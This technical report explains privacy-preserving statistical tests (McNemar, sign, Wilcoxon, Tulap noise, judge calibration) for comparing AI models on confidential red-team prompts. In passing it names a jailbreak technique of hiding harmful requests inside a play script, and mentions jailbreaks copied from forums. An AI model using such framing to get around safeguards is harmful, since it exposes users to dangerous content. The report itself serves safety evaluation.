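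Both remedies become harder when a record belongs to several people. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice asks how Bob is recovering from surgery. Attributing the email only to Alice leaves Bob's secret unprotected. Ganesh and colleagues instead attribute each email to everyone involved, then select a subset in which nobody appears more than k times. Finding the largest such subset is trivial when each record has one owner, but NP-hard when records can have several (no known method is fast on every large case), so they use a simple greedy algorithm that favours records with fewer owners.

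An auditor reading a company's transcripts would face the same problem, since one transcript may involve an engineer, a manager and a customer. Averaging each person's results doesn't solve it, because if Alice wrote prompts jointly with four colleagues, replacing her data could change five people's averages and raise the sensitivity of the mean from 2/n to 10/n. A cap on the number of prompts in which anyone appears still gives a sensitivity of 2k, but it would under-represent attacks that people wrote together.

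### The same grouping affects the error bars

Prompts by one red-teamer often reuse the same trick, which makes them what statisticians call a cluster. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired comparisons, which is equivalent to

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ),

where N is the number of prompts, d_ic is the difference between the two models' scores on prompt i in cluster c, and d̄ is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the prompts in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel. If they tend to favour the same model, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows.

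In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one on the reading test DROP. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the clustered error was 1.62 points and the naive one 0.86, a ratio of 1.9. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.1. These ratios are for single models' scores. In a paired comparison, some of the effect should cancel because a hard passage lowers both models' scores.

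Even weak clustering can matter. If each red-teamer writes 20 prompts, and the differences on any two prompts by the same red-teamer have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7. The z in the running example falls from 2.83 to about 1.66, so the improvement is no longer significant, even before the evaluator adds noise for privacy.

Averaging by person deals with both problems. If the red-teamers worked independently, their 100 averages are independent observations, and the ordinary standard error of those averages accounts for the clustering. When everyone contributes equally, this standard error is the same as Miller's formula, apart from a trivial correction. The sensitivity calculation also treats each person as one unit, so the evaluator needs only one list of who wrote what.

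The same applies on a smaller scale when an evaluator rewrites one private question several times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour, using two sets of 30 questions with six paraphrases of each question. Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit and resamples whole questions to estimate the error. If the questions were private, counting each of the 180 paraphrases in a set as a separate record would overstate the evidence, because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent. It would also overstate the privacy, because replacing one question would change six scores per model.

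Privacy and the standard error need different units if the clusters cut across people. For example, a red-team manager may give everyone the same ten attack templates, so that results on different people's prompts are correlated. The evaluator should calculate the sensitivity by person and the standard error by template. With only ten templates, the comparison may have little more than ten independent observations, however many people took part.

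*The Test of Tests* (2023) suggests splitting the data into groups, analysing each group separately, and combining the results with a private method. If the evaluator keeps all of one person's prompts in the same group, replacing that person changes only one group's result, even without a cap. This person-level version is this report's own derivation. Published work on testing with person-level privacy is recent. Canonne, Gentle and Singhal (2025) describe *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* as the first study of testing distributions in a setting where people add noise to their data before handing it over, which is a harder problem than the one facing an evaluator who already holds the prompts.

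### What the guarantee leaves exposed

Some secrets appear in more than one record, however the evaluator defines a record. In an example from *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves the divorce in the data. Under group privacy, a secret that appears in k people's data has a privacy budget of kε, so its protection weakens as more people share it, though it may be just as sensitive. For example, about 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for a year before they published. The 2022 paper's ideal is "secret-level" privacy, which would protect each secret wherever it appears, but someone would first have to define where every secret begins and ends.

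In red-team data, the shared secret is often an attack technique. Suppose 60 of the 100 red-teamers hide harmful requests inside the script of a play, in 300 prompts altogether. A privacy budget of 1 per person gives that technique a budget of 60, which is practically no protection. A single noisy difference over all 2,000 prompts still reveals little about the technique, because a reader cannot separate those 300 prompts from the rest. But if the evaluator publishes results by type of attack, readers learn that the technique works on the old model. Noise that protects individuals won't hide this, so an evaluator who wants to keep the technique secret has to withhold the breakdown.

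Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Thirty users may copy the same jailbreak from a forum, or thirty employees may paste the same confidential document into a chatbot. If each does so once, the privacy budget for that text is 30ε whether one record is a person's data or a single prompt.

Facts about the whole group also stay visible. If all the conversations come from one company's staff, a published failure rate of 12% may embarrass people who work there, even though the result would have been almost the same without any one person's data. Treating the whole company as one record would hide both this rate and the model comparison.

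The two models don't count as records, because replacing the new model could change its score on all 2,000 prompts, and the release is supposed to reveal such a change. The noise therefore doesn't protect a developer from an unflattering failure rate. It also doesn't stop a model from repeating evaluation prompts that were in its training data.

### When the scoring links records

All these sensitivities assume that replacing one record leaves the scores of the others alone. That is true if a fixed program grades each answer separately, but many evaluators use a language model as a judge and correct its mistakes with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's error rates on a separate calibration set that people have labelled. In the terms of the running example, their formula is

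corrected pass rate = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of answers that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of harmless answers it correctly passes, and q₀ is the share of harmful answers it correctly fails.

The correction removes a bias but gives each calibration record a large influence. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 harmless and 100 harmful answers from other users' private conversations, and the judge passes 95 of the harmless ones and fails 80 of the harmful ones. If it passes 88% of the old model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.88 − 0.20)/0.75, or 90.7%. If one harmless calibration answer that the judge passed is replaced with one that it failed, the corrected rate becomes 0.68/0.74, or 91.9%. That replacement moves the result by 1.2 points, while changing the verdict on one of the 2,000 test prompts would move it by only 0.07 points.

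If both models share one calibration set, most of this effect cancels in the comparison, and the corrected improvement changes only from 2.67 to 2.70 points. But a judge may make different mistakes on different models, which is a reason to calibrate it separately for each. One calibration record could then change the improvement by more than a point. The possible change has no finite upper limit, because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero when the judge does little better than guessing.

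The simplest solution is to calibrate the judge on public answers or on answers written for the purpose. Otherwise, the evaluator can release noisy versions of the test counts and the calibration counts, then apply the correction formula to them as post-processing. If nobody has data in both sets, the two privacy budgets don't have to be added together, since each person's data affects only one of the releases.

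Judges can link records in other ways. If an evaluator has the judge grade 20 transcripts at once to save money, replacing one transcript could change all 20 verdicts, which raises the sensitivity of the difference from 2 to 40. If the judge's instructions include a worked example from a private conversation, replacing that conversation could change every verdict in the dataset.

Cleaning the data can also make one record affect others. Removing near-duplicates is reasonable, but it makes each prompt's survival depend on the other prompts. For example, one long prompt might combine thirty different attacks, each of which also appears as a short prompt. Software that keeps the long prompt might drop the thirty short ones as near-duplicates. Replacing the long prompt would then bring back all thirty, and the difference could change by 32 instead of 2. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*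 (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) cites an attack on privately trained models that exploited such links and made the measured privacy loss more than five times as large.

In the worst case, cleaning links every record to every other, and group privacy then gives a bound too weak to be useful. Hu and colleagues show that the extra privacy loss can be small if one record has a limited effect on the cleaning step, and they calculate it for several common methods, including deduplication. Evaluators can also make the cleaning step private or base it on public data, for example by removing prompts that match a published list of jailbreaks. If each person counts as one record, evaluators can remove duplicates within each person's prompts without affecting anyone else's.

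## How can a pass/fail comparison be tested privately?

If each prompt is one record and the scoring doesn't link prompts, replacing one prompt changes the number of passes by at most 1. For a count like this, statisticians have worked out the most powerful possible private test. But comparing two models takes more than one count, and the ordinary test relies on a total that is also confidential.

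### The most powerful test for one count

Suppose the evaluator first tests only the new model, against a preset standard of passing more than 88% of prompts like these. The null hypothesis is that its pass rate is 88% or lower. At exactly 88%, the evaluator would expect 1,760 passes out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 14.5. In an ordinary test with a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the evaluator declares success only at 1,785 passes or more.

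That sharp cut-off violates differential privacy. An adversary who knows that 1,784 of the other 1,999 prompts passed can infer the last result from the verdict. A private test has to make the verdict random, so that one prompt changes only the probability of success. Let φ(x) be the probability that the test declares success when x prompts pass. Awan and Slavković (2018), in *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data*, showed that the test is private exactly when neighbouring counts satisfy four inequalities:

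φ(x) ≤ e^ε φ(x−1) + δ and φ(x−1) ≤ e^ε φ(x) + δ,

1 − φ(x) ≤ e^ε (1 − φ(x−1)) + δ and 1 − φ(x−1) ≤ e^ε (1 − φ(x)) + δ.

The first pair limits how fast the probability of declaring success can change from one count to the next, and the second pair does the same for the probability of declaring failure. The best test makes φ rise as steeply as these limits allow while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5%. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, if φ is 5% at some count, it is 14%, 37%, 77%, 91% and 97% at the next five, so the private test is almost as decisive as the ordinary one. With ε = 0.1, the rise from 5% to 95% takes about 46 prompts.

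No private test with the same false-positive rate has more power. The optimal φ climbs as fast as possible, so any other test's curve that starts above it must cross below it at some count and stay there. The other test then gives a positive result more often at low counts and less often at high ones. High counts are more likely when the model really meets the standard, so the other test has less power. This holds for every true pass rate above 88%, which makes the optimal test "uniformly most powerful". Awan and Slavković also proved that the test loses no power by ignoring which prompts passed, as long as their order carries no information.

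### Tulap noise

An evaluator doesn't have to compute φ, because adding the right noise to the count and applying an ordinary cut-off gives the same test. Awan and Slavković call the noise Tulap, for "Truncated-Uniform-Laplace". When δ = 0, a computer can generate it as follows:

1. Take a biased coin that lands heads with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is about 63% at ε = 1. Toss it until it lands heads and count the tails.
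2. Do the same again, and subtract the second count of tails from the first. The result is a whole-number version of Laplace noise. At ε = 1 it is zero about 46% of the time.
3. Add a random number drawn evenly from between −½ and ½.

The last step lets the evaluator set the false-positive rate at exactly 5%. With whole numbers, only certain rates are possible. In the ordinary test above, a cut-off of 1,784 gives about 5.1% and a cut-off of 1,785 gives about 4.4%. The even spread of decimals makes the rates in between possible.

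If the evaluator allows a positive δ, the computer also discards extreme noise values and draws again. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the noise always stays between −14 and 14.

Tulap noise has only slightly lower variance than Laplace noise (1.92 against 2 at ε = 1). Its advantage is that the resulting test is exact and provably optimal. Tulap noise protects any whole-number statistic with a sensitivity of 1, and an evaluator can multiply the noise by the sensitivity for other statistics. *Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests* (Awan and Wang, 2022) compared the two kinds of noise in preliminary simulations on statistics with a sensitivity of 1. Tulap did better when the statistic was a whole number, and Laplace did better otherwise.

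### One noisy number gives the p-value and the interval

Let Z be the noisy count. If the noise is −1.3, the evaluator publishes Z = 1,798.7 passes. The p-value is the probability that a fresh count from a model with an 88% pass rate, plus fresh noise, would be at least this high:

p = Σ_x Pr[X = x] × Pr[N ≥ Z − x],

where X is a binomial count with 2,000 trials and a success rate of 0.88, and N is Tulap noise. The computer goes through every possible count from 0 to 2,000, multiplies its probability by the probability that noise would lift it to Z or above, and adds up the products. For Z = 1,798.7 the p-value is about 0.003. No normal approximation enters the calculation, and the privacy noise is already in the null distribution.

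The calculation uses only Z and public numbers, so it is post-processing, and readers can repeat it for a standard of 85% or 90% without further privacy loss. They can also form a confidence interval from all the pass rates that the test would not reject. Here the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 88.5% to 91.2%. *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data* (Awan and Slavković, 2019) proves that the one-sided intervals are optimal, meaning that no other private interval with the same coverage is less likely to include wrong values.

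Even without privacy, no single two-sided test is best against both higher and lower rates. The simplest method doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. A better method computes the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the noisy count would land at least as far from its expected value as Z did. When the null hypothesis is a rate of one half, as in the sign test, this method is the most powerful unbiased private test, where unbiased means that the test rejects a false null hypothesis at least as often as a true one.

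Awan and Slavković compared their test with an older private test that uses a normal approximation. In simulations with 30 records and ε = 1, the older test gave too many false positives when the null rate was low and too few when it was high. The new test's false positive rate stayed at 5% throughout. The noise matters less in larger datasets because its variance stays at about 1.9 while the variance of the count grows, reaching about 211 at 2,000 prompts.

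### What the 2026 tests add

Pass/fail data are unusual in having an optimal private test with a known formula. For most other data, statisticians know that an optimal private test exists between two simple hypotheses, each specifying one exact distribution, but they have no formula for it. *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (Chen, Pasupathy and Awan, 2026) gives tests that are close to optimal for a wide class of problems. MLR stands for monotone likelihood ratio, which means that higher values of some statistic always favour the larger of two parameter values, as more passes favour a higher pass rate.

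Chen and colleagues' method gives each record a score that measures the evidence for one hypothesis over the other, then estimates the average score privately. It spends a small part of the privacy budget on a noisy estimate of the range of the scores. It then clamps scores outside that range to the nearest end, averages all the scores, and adds noise in proportion to the width of the range. Chen and colleagues proved that an earlier method with a fixed range wastes part of the sample, however large the sample is. With enough data, their own method needs about as many records as the best test without privacy.

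The privacy guarantee takes a different form, Gaussian differential privacy, which suits bell-shaped noise. Its parameter μ (Chen and colleagues write it as ε) describes how hard it is to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. This must be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

In simulations with normally distributed data at μ = 1, the new test had the highest power of the private tests with 200 or more records. At μ = 0.5 and 100 records it did poorly, because searching for the range left too little privacy budget for computing the average.

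This adds little when comparing two models on pass/fail scores. The theory assumes continuous scores, with at most one record in each small interval of the search, but 1,800 of the 2,000 differences in the running example are exactly zero. Searching for the range is also unnecessary because every difference lies between −1 and 1. Finally, the discordance rate is a nuisance parameter (an unknown quantity besides the one under test), and Chen and colleagues leave problems with nuisance parameters to future work.

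### The tie problem

Awan and Slavković extended their method to a private sign test. The evaluator counts the pairs in which the first measurement is higher, adds Tulap noise, and calculates the p-value for the null hypothesis that the rate is one half. Replacing one pair changes the count by at most 1, so the noise is as small as before, and the test is exact.

They assume "for simplicity" that no pair is tied. That is reasonable for blood pressure measured to several decimals, but pass/fail scores tie whenever both models pass or both fail, which happens on 90% of the prompts in the example. (Ties also complicate the Wilcoxon test for graded scores.)

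Without a privacy requirement, ties do not affect McNemar's test, which drops them and treats the number of discordant prompts, 200, as fixed. Statisticians call this conditioning on the total.

A private test cannot do this so easily, because the total is confidential. If the evaluator publishes it exactly, an adversary who knows 1,999 of the prompts learns whether the two models disagreed on the last one. Keeping the total secret but using it to calculate the p-value doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation would use the original data again. It would no longer be post-processing, so the privacy guarantee for the noisy count would not cover it.

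An evaluator could decide that the total isn't sensitive. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) develops Semi-DP, a weaker guarantee for data holders who publish some totals exactly, and derives optimal tests for two-by-two tables under it. In the running example, Semi-DP would cover only changes that leave the number of discordant prompts at 200. It could hide which model failed on a prompt, but not whether the models disagreed on it.

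If the total stays confidential, the evaluator doesn't know how much the difference b − c would vary by chance. If the models are equally good and the discordance rate is d, each prompt adds +1 or −1 to the difference with probability d/2 each, and otherwise adds 0. Over n prompts, the difference has a variance of nd. For n = 2,000, the variance is 200 if d is 10% and 2,000 if the models disagree on every prompt. Any private test has to account for this unknown variance.

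Each prompt now has three possible results (+1, 0 and −1) instead of two, and Awan and Slavković cite an impossibility result which suggests that universally optimal private tests may not exist for data with more than two values.

The table compares five private methods with the ordinary McNemar's test on the running example. The z-values use the true counts, as if the random noise were zero, but include the noise variance in the denominator. Power is calculated for the improvement assumed earlier, where only the old model fails on 6% of prompts and only the new model fails on 4%. A published test exists for the release of both counts, and the other private methods are new derivations.

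| Method | Sensitivity | z at ε = 1 | z at ε = 0.1 | Power at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test without privacy | – | 2.83 | 2.83 | 81% |
| Coin toss for each tie | 1 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 15% |
| Noisy difference, worst-case variance | 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | under 0.1% |
| Noisy difference, public discordance rate | 2 | 2.77 | 1.26 | 79% |
| Both discordant counts | 2 | 2.72 | 0.94 | 78% |
| Difference and total | 2 | 2.77 | 1.26 | 79% |

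### Tossing a coin for each tie

The evaluator can break the ties by tossing a fair coin for each one and recording a win for the new model if it lands heads. Every prompt then has a winner, and if the models are equally good, each model wins with probability one half, whatever the discordance rate. The private sign test therefore applies without approximation.

The new model wins 120 discordant prompts and about half of the 1,800 ties, for a total of about 1,020 of 2,000. If the models were equal, it would win 1,000 on average. The standard deviation is √(2,000/4 + 1.92), or about 22.4, so z is 20/22.4, or about 0.9. The two-sided p-value is about 0.37, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.4 to 6.4 percentage points.

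Privacy noise causes almost none of this loss, contributing only 1.92 of a variance of 502, while the coins contribute 450. The coins alone can put z anywhere from about −1 to 2.7, so two evaluators with identical data could get quite different results. The evaluator must toss the coins only once, because repeating the tosses until the result looks good would invalidate the p-value. The evaluator would need about ten times as many prompts to return to the original z.

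Awan and Slavković's optimality theorem applies here only to the data after the coin tosses. No private test could get more power from the 2,000 randomised wins and losses, but one that uses the original data can be far more powerful.

### Releasing the noisy difference

Counting each tie as half a win for each model avoids the randomness of the coin flips. The new model then has exactly 1,020 wins, and its lead over 1,000 is half of b − c, so the evaluator can simply release b − c, which is 40. Its sensitivity is 2, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 2 and a variance of 8.

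To judge whether 40 is large, the evaluator needs the discordance rate. A cautious evaluator assumes the worst case, in which the models disagree on every prompt and the variance is 2,000. Then z is 40/√2,008, or 0.9 again.

Although this z matches the one from coin tosses, the test is much less powerful. The difference has an actual standard deviation of about 14, but the cut-off is 88. The test would almost never give a false positive, but it would detect the assumed improvement only about once in 2,000 attempts. With coin tosses, z varies enough to exceed 1.96 about 15% of the time. The worst-case test would make sense only if the evaluator expected the models to disagree on most prompts.

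The evaluator can do much better with an estimate of the discordance rate from public data, for instance by running both models on a published set of similar prompts. If the estimate is 10%, the variance is 200 + 8 and z is 40/√208, or about 2.8, almost as high as without privacy. At ε = 0.1, the noise variance rises to 800 and z falls to about 1.3, so the result is inconclusive because of privacy noise rather than ties.

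The test is valid only if the models' disagreement rate on the public prompts is close to their rate on the private ones. If the evaluator assumes 10% but the true rate is 15%, the false-positive rate at ε = 1 rises from 5% to about 11%. Such an underestimate is a realistic danger because developers may have trained both models on the public prompts. Both models would then pass most of those prompts and disagree less often than on the private ones. An overestimate is safer because it only reduces the test's power.

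Publishing the noisy difference lets readers make their own assumption about the discordance rate. A published value of 40, for example, is significant for any rate up to about 20%. A reader who finds it implausible that two versions of one model disagree on more than 20% of the prompts can accept the result without knowing the exact rate.

### Releasing both discordant counts

Evaluators who have no suitable public data can release noisy versions of b and c, then estimate the discordance rate from their sum. Replacing a prompt on which only the old model fails with one on which only the new model fails lowers b by 1 and raises c by 1. The changes add up to 2, so each count needs Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε. The test statistic is

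z = (b̃ − c̃)/√(b̃ + c̃ + 16/ε²),

where b̃ and c̃ are the noisy counts and 16/ε² is the variance that the noise adds to their difference. If the evaluator publishes 117.9 and 81.5 at ε = 1, z is 36.4/√215.4, or about 2.5. With the true counts, it would be about 2.7.

A private version of McNemar's test along these lines already exists. Jung and Kwak (2024), in *Highly private large-sample tests for contingency tables*, add normally distributed noise with variance σ² to both discordant counts and use the statistic

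t = (b̃ − c̃)/√(b̃ + c̃ + 2σ²).

They prove that t approaches a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis as the dataset grows, even if the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of the number of records. Their p-value is one-sided, so an evaluator who wants to detect a difference in either direction has to double the smaller tail probability. They developed the test for surveys and official statistics and did not apply it to AI models.

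In Jung and Kwak's simulations, the false-positive rate stayed close to its target at every sample size and noise level they tried. The private test matched the ordinary test's power at about 500 records when the difference was moderate (0.3 on a standard scale of effect sizes), but this took about 8,000 records when the difference was small (0.1). The improvement in the running example is even smaller, about 0.06 by the same formula.

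One of their settings adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count, which corresponds to μ = 0.141. In the running example, this noise has as much variance as the sampling, so t = 40/√400 = 2. An adversary who starts with even odds about one record can guess right at most 53% of the time, nearly the same as with ε = 0.1. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 gives a z of only 0.94, so Gaussian noise appears much better.

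Gaussian and Laplace noise compare differently if the adversary's best case matters more than the average. Gaussian noise allows rare outputs that reveal more, so it never satisfies the strict definition of differential privacy, which requires δ = 0. At μ = 0.141, it satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0.5 and a δ of about one in 100,000. Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 gives a z of about 2.5. An evaluator should therefore decide which guarantee to offer before choosing the noise.

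With Laplace noise, the evaluator can improve on the two noisy counts by releasing the difference b − c and the total b + c instead. Replacing a discordant prompt with one of the other kind changes the difference by 2 and leaves the total the same. Any replacement that changes the total changes both numbers by 1. The two changes therefore add up to at most 2, so a noise scale of 2/ε on each number is enough.

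The difference now has a noise variance of 8/ε² instead of 16/ε², and releasing the total adds no privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, z rises from 0.94 to 1.26, the same value as if the evaluator had known the discordance rate from public data. Readers can still recover the separate counts by adding or subtracting the two released numbers and halving the result. This rearrangement does not help with Gaussian noise.

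*Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* (2025) deals with randomised experiments with yes-or-no results, a related problem. Fisher's sharp null hypothesis is that the treatment changes nobody's outcome. In these experiments each person receives only one treatment, so nobody can check the hypothesis directly. An evaluator, however, sees both models' results on every prompt, and a single discordant prompt shows that the choice of model changed an outcome. McNemar's test addresses the useful question of whether the changes favour one model.

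### Calibrating the cut-off

The usual cut-off of 1.96 is only approximately right when the variance is calculated from noisy counts. The worst mistake is to ignore the privacy noise when running the test. Wang, Lee and Kifer (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hypothesis Tests for Categorical Data*, criticised earlier methods that added noise to the data but did not adjust the test, which made the p-values unreliable. In the running example at ε = 0.1, an evaluator who put the two noisy counts into McNemar's ordinary formula would report a significant difference between equally good models more than 40% of the time.

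Adding 16/ε² to the variance removes most of this error. Part of the remaining error comes from the shape of Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution with the same variance. At ε = 0.1 the noise makes up most of the total variance, and a cut-off of 1.96 gives a false-positive rate of about 5.7% instead of 5%. The same problem occurs with a public discordance rate, where the noisy difference has to reach 65 to be significant but the normal approximation gives 62. The rest of the error comes from the estimated discordance rate, which can be far off when only a few prompts are discordant.

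Simulation can correct for the shape of the noise. The evaluator generates many artificial datasets in which the models are equally good, adds noise from the same distribution as in the real release, calculates z for each dataset, and picks the cut-off that only 5% of the z values exceed. This uses no confidential data, so it causes no further privacy loss.

The simulation still needs a discordance rate, and treating the noisy estimate as exact would bring back part of the problem. A safer method uses the noisy total to calculate an upper limit that the true rate has a 1% probability of exceeding, then uses that limit to test the difference at the 4% level. The total error probability is then at most 5%. In the running example at ε = 1, with the difference and the total released, the limit is about 11.7%. The resulting z of about 2.6 exceeds the cut-off of about 2.05 at the 4% level, so the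 improvement remains significant without any assumption about public data.

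## How can graded scores be tested privately?

Pass/fail grading doesn't distinguish a slightly careless answer from one that explains how to make a nerve agent, so many evaluators have the grader rate each answer, for instance from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). When two models answer the same prompt, the evaluator can subtract one rating from the other. A private test of these differences can use their ranks or their average, or it can be converted from an ordinary test.

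### The Wilcoxon test on six prompts

Unlike the sign test, the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon proposed in 1945, gives larger differences more weight. Suppose the two models get these ratings on six prompts:

| Prompt | Old model | New model | Difference | Rank without zeros | Rank with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | +7 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | +4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | +2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
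| D | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| E | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The evaluator sorts the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and numbers them from the smallest up. Wilcoxon's original version leaves out prompt F because its difference is zero. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks, so C and D both get 2.5. The statistic W adds the ranks of the prompts on which the new model was less harmful and subtracts the others:

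W = 5 + 4 + 2.5 − 2.5 − 1 = 8.

If the models are equally good, each non-zero difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Five differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, and 12 of these give a W of at least 8 or at most −8, so the p-value is 12/32, or 0.375. With more prompts, W is approximately normal with a variance of m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/6, where m is the number of non-zero differences.

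A rank test can favour the model with more total harm. Suppose the harm ratings differ on 400 prompts, and the new model scores one point lower on 300 of them and four points higher on the other 100. The test favours the new model, with a z of about 2.3, although the new model's ratings add up to 100 points more harm. An evaluator who wants to detect a few severe regressions needs a test of the average.

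### Private versions of the Wilcoxon test

The ordinary test calculates the variance of W from the number of non-zero differences, which is confidential for the same reason as the number of discordant prompts. Christine Task and Chris Clifton, who published the first private version in 2016, used a lower bound on that number instead. *A Differentially Private Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test* (Couch, Kazan and colleagues, 2018) describes two variants of Task and Clifton's test. The "high utility" variant assumes that at least 30% of the differences are non-zero. It isn't differentially private, because the guarantee fails for datasets that break this assumption, such as the running example, where only 10% are non-zero. The "high privacy" variant adds 15 artificial pairs with an infinite positive difference and 15 with an infinite negative one, so at least 30 differences are always non-zero. This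 bound is usually far below the true number, which greatly reduces the test's power.

Task and Clifton's method for setting the cut-off was also more conservative than necessary. They added a limit for chance in the sample to a limit for the privacy noise, although the two rarely reach their limits at once. They also used the wrong formula for the Laplace distribution when calculating the noise limit, so their published cut-offs were incorrect. They confirmed the error to Couch and colleagues, who corrected it before comparing the tests.

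Couch and colleagues avoid using the confidential number by keeping the zeros in the ranking, as the statistician John Pratt suggested in 1959. Prompt F gets rank 1 and contributes nothing to W, but it raises every other rank by one. W becomes 6 + 5 + 3.5 − 3.5 − 2 = 9. The test then compares W with a normal distribution whose variance depends only on the total number of pairs, n, which is public.

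The sensitivity of W is at most 2n. For example, with six prompts, if the difference on prompt A changes from +7 to −7, W falls from 9 to −3, a change of 12. A replacement can also move a record from a low rank r to a higher rank r′. If the record's sign also changes, its contribution changes by r + r′. The r′ − r records it overtakes each drop by one rank, so the total change is at most 2r′, and so at most 2n. The evaluator therefore adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2n/ε. To find the p-value, a computer then does a post-processing step in which it draws millions of values from the null distribution, each a normally distributed number plus Laplace noise, and counts how many are more extreme than the noisy W.

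Simulation gives much lower cut-offs than adding two limits. For 100 pairs at ε = 1, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs a W of 1.83 sampling standard deviations with simulation and 3.09 with the corrected Task–Clifton method. At ε = 0.1, the cut-offs are 8.1 and 15.2.

### An experiment with a very large effect

Couch and colleagues compared the tests on simulated pairs from two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means one standard deviation apart. They counted how many pairs each test needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

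| Test | Pairs at ε = 1 | Pairs at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wilcoxon test, without privacy | 14 | 14 |
| Couch and colleagues | 32 | about 236 |
| Task and Clifton, high utility | 80 | 588 |
| Task and Clifton, high privacy | 122 | about 2,974 |

Both changes helped. When Couch and colleagues gave the older variants simulated cut-offs but did not change how they handled zeros, the variants performed better than before but not as well as the new test. They also tried real data on New York taxi drivers, comparing each driver's trips on two consecutive days. With samples of 400 drivers and ε = 1, the private test detected differences almost as often as the ordinary test.

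A model comparison like the running example needs far more than the 32 pairs that are enough in the simulation. The average difference in the simulation is 0.71 standard deviations of the differences. In the running example, the average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.316, a ratio of 0.063. This effect is about eleven times smaller, so an ordinary test needs about 125 times as many pairs to detect it.

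The noise added for privacy matters relatively less when the effect is small, because detecting a small effect already takes many prompts. With n prompts, the noise variance is about 24/(ε²n) times the sampling variance. At ε = 1, that ratio is roughly 0.7 for 32 prompts but only 0.012 for 2,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise variance would slightly exceed the sampling variance even with 2,000 prompts.

Very small datasets limit how large W can be. With ten pairs, W can't exceed 55, the value it takes when all ten differences favour the same model. The two-sided cut-off at ε = 1 is 70, so even that result can be significant only if the noise raises W enough.

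### When most differences are zero

The simulated pairs never tie, but successive versions of a model often give equally harmless answers to most prompts. In further simulations with 500 pairs, Couch and colleagues found that the p-values barely changed when 30% of the differences were zero, but the test became far too conservative when 90% were zero.

Zeros take the lowest ranks, which contribute little to the variance of W. If a share s of the differences is zero, the true variance is about 1 − s³ times the assumed variance. That is 97% when s is 0.3, but 27% when s is 0.9.

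In the running example, the 1,800 ties take ranks 1 to 1,800. The 200 discordant prompts all have a difference of one, so they share an average rank of 1,900.5, and W is 40 × 1,900.5, or about 76,000. The test assumes a standard deviation of about 52,000, although the true value is about 27,000. At ε = 1, z is therefore about 1.5 instead of 2.8. False positives would occur about once in 5,000 tests instead of once in 20, and power would be about 17%, hardly better than the power from tossing a coin for each tie. Graded scores would not help much, because even if the 200 differences varied in size, their ranks would run from 1,801 to 2,000, and the largest would count only 11% more than the smallest.

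Estimating the number of zeros privately is worth the privacy budget here, although Couch and colleagues say that it isn't in most circumstances. Suppose the evaluator spends 0.1 of a total budget of 1 on a noisy count of the non-zero differences, and 0.9 on W. As in the pass/fail test, the evaluator turns the noisy count into an upper limit and tests at the 4% level. A count of 200 gives a limit of 239. With the variance of the top 239 ranks, z is about 2.6, well above the cut-off of about 2.05. This adjustment is a new derivation.

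### Giving large ranks less weight

The noise in the Wilcoxon test has to hide a change in the highest rank. *Differentially private scale testing via rank transformations and percentile modifications* (Levine and Ramsay, 2025) reduces the noise by replacing each rank r with a function ψ(r) that grows more slowly, such as its logarithm or arctangent. The method can also set a fixed share of the lowest ranks to zero. If it sets Q ranks to zero, the sensitivity is at most 2ψ(n − Q).

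The simulations used 500 datasets of 100 normally distributed pairs for each setting. At ε = 0.5, the arctangent raised power from 49% to 72%. At ε = 1 both versions had 93% power, and at ε = 5 plain ranks did slightly better. Levine and Ramsay recommend the arctangent with q = 0.25 for budgets of 1 or less, although its advantage at ε = 1 (95% power against 93%) is small enough to be chance.

The gain comes from counting all but the lowest few ranks almost equally, since the arctangent of 10 is 1.47 and that of any larger number is below 1.58. This makes the transformed test nearly a sign test, and its ratio of noise variance to sampling variance is about a third of the plain Wilcoxon test's. When the noise dominates, the evaluator does better by ignoring the size of the differences.

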